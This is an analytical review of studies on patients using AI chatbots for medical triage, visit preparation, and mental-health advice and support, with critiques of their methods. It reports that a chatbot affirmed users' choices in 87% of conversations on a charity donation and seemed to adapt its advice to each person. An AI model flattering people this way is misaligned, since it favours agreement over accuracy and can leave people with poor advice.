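
One way to make referrals selective and easy to explain is to base them on flowcharts instead of the LLM's judgment. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Health* in 2026) describes a chatbot built at the University of California San Diego that uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's family medical guide. Each chart is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a recommendation, such as self-care, an appointment or emergency care.

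The chatbot picks a chart based on the person's age, sex and opening sentence. It then asks the chart's questions in ordinary language and classifies each reply as yes, no or unclear. If a reply is unclear, it asks again before moving on. Anyone who wants to know why it recommended the emergency room can follow the path through the chart, and a doctor who disagrees with a step can edit it.

The researchers tested how well the chatbot chose a chart and interpreted replies separately, using messages that four LLMs had written in the role of patients. The chatbot chose the right chart on its first try for 84.7% of 2,000 opening sentences. A simpler search put the right chart among its top three 95.3% of the time, so the researchers suggest letting people choose from a short list. For 99.1% of 37,200 replies, the chatbot either interpreted the reply correctly or stayed on the same question when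 the reply was unclear.

Errors add up over a conversation. If a chart takes five questions and each has a 0.9% chance of a wrong turn, about 96% of conversations get through without one. Multiplying by the chance of starting on the right chart gives about 81%, assuming the errors are independent. Most of the loss comes from choosing the chart, which depends on one sentence. Chest pain and shortness of breath, for instance, often occur together but have separate charts.

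These tests show that the chatbot can follow the charts, but not how often the charts give the right advice or whether real patients would answer as clearly as simulated ones. In the Oxford experiment, real patients answered less clearly. No one has measured whether people are more willing to go to hospital when they can see which of their answers led the chatbot to recommend it.

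## Patients who consult an AI before seeing their doctor

Many patients now consult a chatbot before they see a doctor. If a man with a sore calf reads in a chatbot's answer that he needs a scan, he may ask for one, and the doctor has to decide whether to order it. The answer can then affect his care even if he leaves every decision to the doctor.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. The experiment involved real patients, and its main results come from hospital records, whereas most of the experiments described so far used imagined patients and ratings.

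### Randomising doctors, then patients

The experiment ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 117 of the hospital's doctors to an "exposed" group and 62 to an "unexposed" group. Patients who booked online with an exposed doctor had a 50% chance of receiving a link to a chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. Patients of unexposed doctors never received one.

The experiment produced 5,828 completed visits by patients with access to the chatbot, 5,838 visits to the same doctors by patients without access, and 6,010 visits to unexposed doctors. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of access. Comparing the last two shows whether meeting AI-prepared patients changed how doctors treated their other patients. The experiment detected no such change, and the exposed doctors' practice matched that of the unexposed doctors again as soon as it ended.

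A startup had built the chatbot by adapting an unnamed general-purpose LLM. Patients used it before 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). Younger people, men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. Most conversations (81.5%) consisted of one message and one reply, and in two-thirds of their messages, patients described symptoms and asked what was wrong.

Patients there had little other guidance. They booked specialists directly, without seeing a general practitioner first, and a consultation lasted about nine minutes.

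### What the chatbot recommended

The researchers used GPT-4o to classify what the chatbot said about tests and drugs. For each topic a reply mentioned, GPT-4o judged whether the reply recommended it and whether the reply included a caution, such as a warning about a side effect or the risk of self-medication.

| Topic | Recommended, no caution | Recommended with a caution | Caution only | Neither |
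|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| General medication | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 4.6% |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 5.3% |

The chatbot gave a caution in 69.7% of mentions of general medication, 87.6% of mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of mentions of Traditional Chinese Medicine. It usually brought up these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.2% of its replies.

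Chen and colleagues call this advice "directional" because it steers people away from drugs and towards tests. That description is a bit strong for general medication, which the chatbot recommended in 63% of mentions. Most of those recommendations came with a warning, but a warning isn't advice to avoid a drug. The chatbot leaned clearly against only antibiotics and Traditional Chinese Medicine.

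The coding rules also widened the contrast. One reply told a patient to go to hospital for a blood count only if a fever lasted beyond the third day, yet it was coded as recommending a test without caution.

### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

The table shows how access to the chatbot affected the visit. The last column gives the estimated effect on people who used the chatbot.

| Outcome | Average across visits | Effect of offering access, in points | Estimated effect of use, in points |
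|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −26.7 |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −12.9 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −8.9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16.1 |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7.0 |

Prescriptions of antibiotics and Traditional Chinese Medicine each fell by about 12% relative to their usual rates, compared with 5% for prescriptions overall. These larger drops fit the chatbot's stronger warnings about both treatments. The drop in return visits is much less certain than the changes in prescribing and testing and could be due to chance.

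Total spending averaged 206 RMB per visit and hardly changed. Patients with access spent about 7 RMB less on drugs and 6 RMB more on tests, though the increase for tests could be due to chance. The estimated change in total spending is uncertain by about 14 RMB (7%) in either direction, so the experiment rules out only a large change.

### From the offer to actual use

Most patients who received the link ignored it, so the effect of offering access understates the effect of using the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 patients get the offer, 171 use it, and the offer leads to 46 fewer patients with a prescription. If all 46 were users, the chatbot lowered the prescription rate among users by 46 / 171, or about 27 percentage points. The same calculation for tests, with 27 fewer patients tested, gives 27 / 171, or about 16 points.

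The calculation assumes that the offer changed nothing for people who didn't use the chatbot. This may not be quite true, because the hospital also sent everyone with access a message encouraging them to use the tool before their visit. The message may have led some non-users to think harder about their questions or ask a different AI. If the offer reduced prescriptions by even one point among non-users, the estimate for users would drop from 27 points to 22.

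The estimate also applies only to patients like those who accepted the offer. A retired farmer who ignored the link might respond differently if a relative persuaded him to use it.

An effect of 27 points is remarkably large for a chatbot that usually gave a single reply, and the conversation logs are a further reason for doubt. Using the chatbot supposedly lowered prescribing of Traditional Chinese Medicine by 12.9 points, but the subject came up in only 11% of replies, and so in at most 14% of conversations. If warnings about it were the only cause, almost every conversation that mentioned it must have prevented a prescription. However, the true effect may be much smaller than 12.9 points, since the uncertainty range runs from about 5 to 21, and patients may also have become warier of drugs in general.

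### Who deferred to whom

The researchers surveyed patients after their visits. Among those with access to the chatbot, 84.5% intended to comply fully with the doctor's advice, compared with about 90% of the others. After adjusting for patients' characteristics and which doctor they saw, the difference was 4.1 percentage points and unlikely to be due to chance. Patients with access were also less likely to be very satisfied (83.3% against about 86%). The adjusted difference in satisfaction could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding.

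Only 13% of patients answered, and the rate was lower among those with access (11.0%) than among other patients of the same doctors (13.5%). This difference in response rates can't by itself explain the whole gap in intended compliance. If patients with access had responded at the higher rate, about 148 more of them would have answered. Even if all of these additional patients had said they intended to comply fully, the unadjusted gap would have shrunk only from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6.

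Hospital records show that patients with access to the AI were about as likely as those without it to buy the drugs their doctors prescribed and complete the tests they ordered. Perhaps patients voiced their doubts during the visit, so doctors didn't write prescriptions that patients would have ignored.

Doctors seemed to find the AI-prepared patients clearer but less compliant, though the evidence for both is weak. Of the exposed doctors who answered a survey, 27 of 109 said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 12 of 62 unexposed doctors. At the unexposed doctors' rate, the 27 would have been 21, so the finding depends on about six doctors. The share who called their patients very compliant was 5.7 points lower among exposed doctors.

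There is better evidence that some doctors yielded more than others. Among doctors who called patients' outside medical knowledge "very helpful", access to the chatbot cut prescriptions by 10.4 points and raised testing by 9.4. Among the rest, prescriptions fell by 3.5 points and testing barely changed.

Chen and colleagues also report that the effects were "largely absent" among doctors who emphasised their own authority. Their prescribing figures don't support this. Access lowered prescribing by 3.2 points among doctors who strongly agreed that patients should closely follow recommendations, and by 6.8 points among the others. Doctors answered these questions after the experiment, so a month of seeing patients who had prepared with AI may have influenced their answers.

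The chatbot's advice therefore took effect only if the patient, and then the doctor, accepted it. A doctor who is open to patients' suggestions follows more of the chatbot's good advice, but also more of its bad advice unless the doctor can tell which is which.

### Whether patients were better off

Chen and colleagues rightly don't say whether the overall effect was good or bad. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics. In the experiment, antibiotic prescribing fell by 2.2 points among the doctors who had prescribed the most beforehand, compared with 0.3 points among the others. This suggests that some of the missing prescriptions would have been unnecessary.

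But nobody checked whether individual patients had needed the drugs or the tests. Going without an antibiotic is sensible for a cold but dangerous for bacterial pneumonia, and both count as one fewer prescription. The extra tests may have found diseases that doctors would otherwise have missed, or may have wasted patients' money. Lower compliance could also be good or bad, depending on whether the doctor's advice was right.

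The only health-related outcome in the records was whether patients came back to the same hospital within two weeks. Patients may not return because they have recovered, given up, or gone somewhere else. The experiment therefore shows that patients and doctors relied on the chatbot's advice, but not whether they relied on it appropriately.

### Does fear of lawsuits explain the chatbot's caution?

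Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's lean to how developers train LLMs. A developer could be sued if its model recommends a drug that harms someone, while patients and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published rules at the time included legal protection among their goals.

The researchers also gave the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to check for the same tendency. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions. For medications, the share ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers argue that differences this large must reflect design choices, because the medical evidence is the same for every developer.

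The comparison is good evidence that the tendency isn't limited to one chatbot, but much weaker evidence about whether liability explains it, because ordinary medical caution would produce most of the same pattern. Before anyone has examined the patient, it makes sense to suggest a test that could identify the problem and to be careful about drugs that might not suit it. The chatbot also warned most often about antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria, and Traditional Chinese Medicine, which has less standardised evidence.

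Variation between models isn't specific evidence of lawyers' influence either, because differences in training data or writing style could also produce it. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, yet GPT-4o recommended medications without caution more than half the time, while GPT-5.5 was about as cautious as the Sichuan chatbot. (Part of this difference arose because the classifier counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as plain recommendations.) OpenAI may have become more worried about lawsuits in the time between the two models' releases, but Sharma's audit found that medical disclaimers, probably the easiest legal protection to add, had almost disappeared from new models by early 2025.

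The experiment also can't show that the chatbot's lean caused the changes in care, because every patient with access got the same chatbot. Well-informed patients may receive fewer drugs whatever their source of information. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier Chinese study by Janet Currie and colleagues, which didn't involve AI, in which actors posing as patients visited doctors. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to actors who showed some knowledge of the drugs, and were less courteous to those actors.

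A better test would give some patients a chatbot that weighs the cost of tests as carefully as the risks of drugs. If those patients' prescriptions fell as much but their tests did not increase, the lean would explain the increase in tests but not the drop in prescriptions. Testing the claim about liability would require a different experiment, such as comparing versions of one model trained with and without legal protection as a goal.

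### Studies with happier patients

Three other studies give a more favourable picture of AI use before a visit. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Google researchers of an AI agent that helps people prepare for an appointment. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) draws on interviews and survey data from people in China who already used AI for their symptoms.

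The studies asked different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

| Study | What the AI did | Compared with | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answered patients' questions | No chatbot | Prescriptions, tests, spending, survey answers |
| Tao and colleagues | Took a history and wrote a report for the doctor | No chatbot | Length of visit, ratings, doctors' notes |
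| Tan and colleagues | Helped patients plan the visit | A plain chatbot | How prepared patients felt |
| Ding and Wang | Whatever users had asked of it | Nothing | AI users' trust in doctors |

### When the doctor sees the AI's report

In the trial by Tao and colleagues, 2,069 patients or their carers saw 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the patients or carers first spent about three and a half minutes using a chatbot called PreA, which ran on a small OpenAI model. The specialist read PreA's report before the patient came in.

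Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who had not. Users rated both ease of communication and satisfaction at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 and 3.41 among patients without PreA. In Sichuan, both measures had tended in the opposite direction.

The most likely reason is that the doctor also had the AI's report. Patients in Sichuan had to bring up the chatbot's advice themselves during a short visit with a doctor who hadn't seen it. With PreA, the doctor knew the symptoms and the AI's suggested diagnoses before the visit began, so the patient had less to explain and didn't have to defend the AI's advice. The ratings may also be somewhat inflated because patients knew whether they had used the new tool.

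Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference in what doctors wrote about diagnoses, tests or treatment. This seems to contradict the Sichuan result, especially since everyone in the PreA groups used the chatbot. But the researchers compared doctors' notes, parts of which were often blank, and didn't report how many patients received a drug or a test.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study in Boston, also passed the AI's conversation on to the doctor. In it, 100 patients talked to AMIE, a Google research system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, before an urgent care appointment. Patients' attitudes to AI improved, and doctors said the transcripts helped them prepare. The study had no comparison group, and a physician watched every chat and corrected any errors with the patient straight afterwards, a safeguard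 that ordinary chatbot users can't count on.

AMIE also drafted treatment plans, which neither the patients nor their doctors saw. Raters who didn't know who had written each plan found AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. Recommending tests too freely could explain both weaknesses, although AMIE also had to plan without examining anyone.

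### Feeling prepared

Google's visit-preparation agent asks about the upcoming appointment, explains what is likely to happen, and helps the user write a list of questions. Tan and colleagues compared it with a chatbot that ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had no instructions on how to prepare someone for a visit. Their analysis covered 802 US adults.

| Share of users who, right after the conversation, | Preparation agent | Plain chatbot |
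|---|---|---|
| felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| were satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |

Because both groups used an AI, these figures show the benefit of a structured conversation over an open-ended one, but not whether either is better than arriving with no AI advice or with a handwritten list of questions. The groups may also have differed from the start, since most of the 5,960 people randomised never started a conversation or had one that didn't qualify. Among the remaining conversations, 35% in the agent group and 23% in the other concerned a specialist appointment. The agent's advantage on all three measures in the table remained after adjustment for such differences.

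There is little evidence about what happened at the appointments. Only 59 respondents to a later survey had seen a clinician by then. Among them, 33 of the 46 agent users and 9 of the 13 plain chatbot users had raised topics from their lists, almost the same share. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so feeling well prepared isn't a sign that the preparation was good.

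Patients can like an AI's help before a visit and still be less happy with the visit itself. In Sichuan, 84% of the chatbot users who answered the survey called the chatbot very helpful. Arriving with five good questions for a nine-minute appointment gives a patient more ways to be disappointed.

### Do AI users trust their doctors more?

In October 2026, Yesil reported in *Patients using AI trust their doctors more* that generative AI was making patients more trusting and cooperative. The claim comes from Ding and Wang's study, which can't support it because all 546 people surveyed had used AI to interpret symptoms. Without non-users for comparison, the study can't show whether AI users trusted doctors more.

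In the survey, people who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also trusted doctors more (a correlation of 0.49). The researchers' explanation is that AI can confirm what the doctor said and help patients understand the doctor's reasoning. People who reported more of either effect did tend to trust doctors more.

However, the survey asked about everything at once, and the analysis did not adjust for age, education or health. All six main measures were correlated with each other, at between 0.44 and 0.63, which could happen simply because some people give favourable answers to most questions. The AI consultation and the doctor's appointment also didn't have to concern the same illness.

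One small survey, *The double-edged sword of generative AI in dermatology*, did include non-users. Among its 60 skin patients, recent AI users were more satisfied with communication than non-users but saw no more empathy in their doctors. The patients had chosen whether to use AI, so the difference in satisfaction may have existed before they used it. The Sichuan experiment avoids this problem by assigning access at random. It found lower intended compliance but didn't measure trust in the doctor directly.

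Ding and Wang's 48 interviews are more informative than their survey because they show how trust in a doctor can rise or fall after a patient consults an AI. One patient with stomach pain suspected a virus, but the AI and the doctor both attributed the pain to recent meals, and the patient trusted the doctor more as a result. Another patient had radiating pain, and the AI suggested it could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and wanted to examine the breast. The patient lost some trust in that doctor after a second doctor confirmed that shingles could cause such pain and nobody found a problem in the breast.

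An experiment on mental health advice also found that an AI's second opinion made a doctor more credible when it agreed with the doctor and less credible when it disagreed (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Disagrees*).

Patients can reasonably lose trust in a doctor who was wrong about the cause of their symptoms, but that doctor may still have been right to check for something more dangerous. A chatbot's agreement with a doctor can also mislead patients. If a patient tells a chatbot the doctor's diagnosis and asks whether it makes sense, a "yes" should add little to the patient's confidence because it isn't an independent opinion.

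Doctors can explain why they disagree with an AI's advice only if they know about the disagreement. Many of the people Ding and Wang interviewed hid their AI use because they feared seeming to distrust the doctor. Those who mentioned it generally got fuller explanations. One patient had learned from an AI that irrigation might relieve an infected gum. When the dentist recommended pulling the tooth, the patient asked about trying irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. In Sichuan, where the hospital had sent the chatbot link, 81% of the chatbot users who answered the survey said they had told their doctor about it.

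## Advice and support on mental health

A scan can show whether a sore calf is caused by a blood clot. There is rarely a similar test for someone who asks a chatbot why they can't get out of bed, or whether to leave an unhappy relationship. If they follow the advice and feel better three weeks later, the advice may have worked, or they may have felt better anyway. This makes it hard for people to learn which adviser deserves more weight, and for researchers to score advice as right or wrong.

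Feeling understood is also part of the benefit of mental health support. If some of the comfort in a kind message comes from believing that another person cares, the same words help less when they come from a machine, and a person who rates them lower is not making a mistake. By contrast, a skin diagnosis is equally correct whoever gives it, so its source matters only as a clue to its accuracy.

A person's mental state can also affect how they judge advice. Someone who feels hopeless may dismiss good advice because nothing seems likely to help, while someone who feels anxious may favour whichever adviser reassures them.

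According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, recent surveys suggest that nearly a quarter of US adults and 13% of adolescents have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. Warnings may do little to stop people turning to chatbots for company. Zhou and colleagues tested fuller warnings and found no clear effect on people's preference for LLMs as companions.

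### What people did after one conversation

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with people who had talked to a chatbot about a personal problem. Most of the team were from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents, each of whom chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed their chosen topic, with different instructions to the model, and the ninth talked about hobbies and interests.

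Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal topic said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies. The rate for hobbies makes the higher one less surprising, because it suggests that many people will report following a chatbot's suggestions whatever the subject. But advice about a hobby is probably easier and more pleasant to follow, so the 16-point gap could understate how seriously people took the personal advice.

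Giving the model details about the person, such as their age and answers to earlier questions, raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling the model to give more actionable advice made no clear difference.

The researchers had an LLM rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. They didn't vary these stakes experimentally, which would have been hard to do ethically. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and how often they followed advice had no clear relationship with its stakes. They followed advice most often when the problem was moderately severe and least often when it was very severe, though 62% of people with very severe problems still said they had followed it.

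Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people did not adjust their reliance on advice to the stakes, but the evidence is a little weaker than this suggests. They estimated that people followed advice less when the stakes were higher, and the range around that estimate only just included zero. People with the most severe problems were also the least likely to follow the advice.

Also, following high-stakes advice is overreliance only if the advice is bad, and participants saw hardly any bad advice. A second model screened every message and had GPT-4o rewrite any that seemed harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged messages, they judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. Participants were willing to act on a chatbot's personal advice, but the trial can't show whether they would have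 rejected advice that was wrong.

The advice also did not make people measurably better off. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal topic scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, possibly because talking about hobbies cheered people up. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up. About 6–8% of people in each group had got noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety.

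People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this may not mean the advice helped, because the difference was if anything larger in the hobby group. People who are ready to make changes may both follow suggestions and start to feel better, and some may simply give favourable answers to both questions.

These results come from a general population and one short conversation. The researchers chose not to study people in crisis or heavy users, who might respond very differently.

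### Trusted advice that changed nothing

The 75.6% figure is based on self-reports, which are weak evidence, and an experiment with real money gives a reason for caution. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*). Before deciding, some discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

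People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human adviser (by 0.92 standard deviations) and its advice as more convincing. Yet they planned to give similar amounts: £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences between these amounts could be due to chance.

The advice was about a charity donation rather than mental health, and neither kind of adviser pushed people far from their own views. When advisers suggested an amount, it averaged about £36 for both the model and the humans. When asked on its own, the model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so it seems to have adapted to the person it was talking to. It explicitly or implicitly affirmed the person's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People who saw their adviser, human or AI, as more agreeable also saw it as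 less manipulative.

Whether people judge advice by how understood they feel matters more for mental health than for charity. Someone describing a quarrel with their sister gives only one side of it, and an adviser who agrees with that side will seem understanding. People who judge advice this way will tend to favour agreement over accuracy, and they may never find out that the advice was poor.

Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy on everyday moral dilemmas but were equally persuaded by LLMs. In their summary of the study in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report that people seldom adopted advice that came with a bad justification. Lay people can judge an argument about whether to break a promise far more easily than a medical argument about a mole, and they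 may also be able to judge the reasons given for some personal advice.

### Comfort with a human or an AI label

Experiments on emotional support use the same basic design as those on medical answers, except that participants usually describe something that happened to them and rate a reply written for them.

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and sent them a reply written by Bing Chat or by another person. Each reply was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, whether or not that was true. USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* reports that people felt more heard by the AI's messages than by the human ones, but less heard when they believed that a message came from an AI. The two effects were about the same size. With correct labels, people felt equally heard by both, according to *Third-party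 evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The human writers were strangers with no training in giving support, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a therapist or a close friend.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI, separately from its content. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a human was the author. Participants who suspected that the supposed human author had used AI also found the reply less empathetic.

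In the first of these studies, the label made a difference of 0.34 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.27 that Reis and colleagues found in empathy ratings of medical answers. A Stanford student replicated the first study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 272 people and found a difference of 0.47 (Zhao, 2025, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). Both groups in the replication gave the replies average empathy ratings above 8 on a 10-point scale.

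The effect of labelling a reply as human or AI depended on what the reply expressed. In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, researchers prompted the model to stress one of three things: understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person. Replies that stressed understanding got nearly the same ratings under both labels, but those that expressed shared feeling or care were rated higher when labelled as human. People seem willing to believe that a machine understands how they feel, but less willing to believe that it shares their feelings or cares about them.

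That pattern fits the idea that the discount is partly accurate. On the usual view of chatbots, "I feel your pain" is false when one writes it, so readers who discount it are responding to a real difference. The pattern also suggests that a chatbot loses little by being open about what it is, as long as it concentrates on showing that it has understood.

One experiment found much weaker effects. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked 641 people to rate advice, written by either people or GPT-4, for somebody facing a break-up. Participants saw the advice with a human label, an AI label or no label. The table shows how satisfied they said they would be with the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5.

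| Real author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Without a label, GPT-4's advice scored 0.48 points higher than the human advice. GPT-4's advice scored 0.22 points lower when labeled as AI than when labeled as human, but this difference was not significant by the strict standard the researchers had set. The effect was in the same direction as in Rubin's studies, which suggests that the AI label still lowered scores, but by less.

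Two features of the design could have reduced the effect. Participants were judging advice about somebody else's relationship, so they had less reason to mind whether the writer cared. The researchers had also picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, which may have made an AI label easier to forget.

### Choosing who to talk to

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a series of distressing events and choose a reply to each, truthfully labelled as human or AI. Participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time in the first three studies, but in the first two they rated GPT-4o's replies more than 0.8 points higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale.

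Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies in those two studies. The third used replies from trained crisis responders and other people whose writing had scored well, and the AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points. Much of the AI's advantage in such studies may therefore come from comparing it with people who aren't especially good at comforting others in writing.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, whatever their choice, for a five-minute chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next.

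The AI got clearly better ratings than the human listeners only from people who had wanted an AI. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who got a human, but their other ratings were about the same. An LLM scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them.

Before the chat, people who chose the AI expected a human to be about as supportive as the AI but far more judgmental. However, people who talked to a human, whichever they had chosen, found the listener much less judgmental than they had expected.

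Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Beforehand, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had wanted an AI. Shi and colleagues stress the AI's appeal, but a few minutes with a friendly stranger appears to have changed more people's preferences than talking to a chatbot did. This comparison is rough because the questions asked before and after weren't identical.

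Longer use seems to shift people towards AI. In a study the team ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on topics that depended on their randomly assigned group. Before and after, they said whether they would discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would with a human, and they could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
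|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The group that discussed non-personal topics barely changed, so the shift probably came from the content of the conversations and not just from a month of using ChatGPT. At the end of the study, most participants still said they would choose a human. The study recorded people's stated preferences but not whom they turned to.

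Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found something similar when people got relationship advice from a chatbot over five days. Each day, the 992 participants became slightly more willing to take its advice. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The third group, whose chatbot drew on a long questionnaire about them, did not. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it is unclear whether comfort would have fallen without one.

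### When an AI contradicts the therapist

Chen, Sun and colleagues ran their experiment on AI second opinions in a mental health setting, and found that an AI's agreement made a doctor more credible. According to *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), the researchers, led from Penn State, offered 135 US adults an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a common talking treatment. In the same session, participants could then get a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

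Agreement between the AI and the doctor increased people's confidence in the recommendation. Disagreement made the doctor seem lazier and the medical question seem more uncertain, especially to people who see machines as more accurate and objective than humans.

It is reasonable for patients to become less sure of a doctor's answer when an AI disagrees with it. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The chance that the doctor is right rises to 94% if they agree and falls to 50% if they disagree. Thinking the doctor lazy for consulting an AI is harder to justify, since consulting takes extra effort, although patients may suspect that the doctor is leaving the thinking to the AI.

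But an AI also played Dr. Alex, because giving every participant a comparable session would have been impractical with a team of real doctors. Both effects appeared only when people perceived the doctor as human-like, as more than half did. The study is therefore indirect evidence about real therapists, whom patients may have known for months and have other reasons to trust. The study also had no right answer, since CBT suits many people with everyday stress and CareBot's disagreement gave participants no information about whether CBT would suit them.

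The researchers suggest ways to soften the effect. A doctor could explain why the AI might be wrong, for instance because its data came mostly from white, Western patients. That explanation gives patients something to weigh. The doctor could instead say that a tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring, without mentioning a disagreement. This may protect patients' trust in the doctor, but it withholds the fact they need to decide how much trust is appropriate.

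### When someone is in crisis

A person who tells a chatbot that they want to die needs help from a human soon, and chatbots usually give them the number of a crisis line. The most important fact about such a referral is how many people then call, but there is little direct evidence on this. None of the studies in this section recorded whether anyone contacted a crisis line or a therapist because a chatbot had suggested it. Luettgau and colleagues gave everyone information about mental health support at the end of each session, so their trial can't show what difference that information made.

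The closest evidence comes from the month-long ChatGPT study, in which Shi and colleagues used LLMs to count how often ChatGPT offered support resources. People who received more of these offers were more likely to prefer AI for personal issues at the end of the study and less likely to prefer a human. The offers may not have caused this, because 12 of the 13 behaviours they counted showed the same pattern, including users sharing their problems and ChatGPT expressing empathy. People who talk about painful things get more offers of help and may also grow more attached to the chatbot, even if the offers have no effect.

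Referrals for physical illness suggest that many people will not follow an AI's advice to seek mental health care. When NHS 111, a service staffed by people, told callers to go to an emergency department, only 42% went. An AI may also fail to make the referral at all. ChatGPT Health's crisis message disappeared when researchers added normal laboratory results to the prompt.

There is a reasonable argument for a short, abrupt handoff, in which the chatbot gives a crisis line number and declines to say more. The message is quick to read and hard to misunderstand, and it limits the time the model has to do harm. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Association for Psychological Science that validating language can be very harmful in the wrong context. In a long conversation with someone suicidal, a chatbot has many chances to validate the wrong thing.

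The argument against an abrupt handoff is that someone who has just disclosed something very difficult may feel rejected if the AI only gives them a phone number and ends the conversation. They may then leave and be less honest next time. This is plausible, but none of these studies compared an abrupt handoff with a gentler one, so it remains a guess.

The alternative is to give the number at once and keep talking. More people might then call, because the chatbot can ask what is stopping them, or fewer might, if the conversation is comforting enough to replace the call. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 100 people call after an abrupt handoff and the rest leave. If the chatbot keeps talking, only 25 call straight away, but the other 75 stay in the conversation. The chatbot then has to persuade five of them, or one in 15, to reach 30 calls. Nobody knows whether the real figures are similar.

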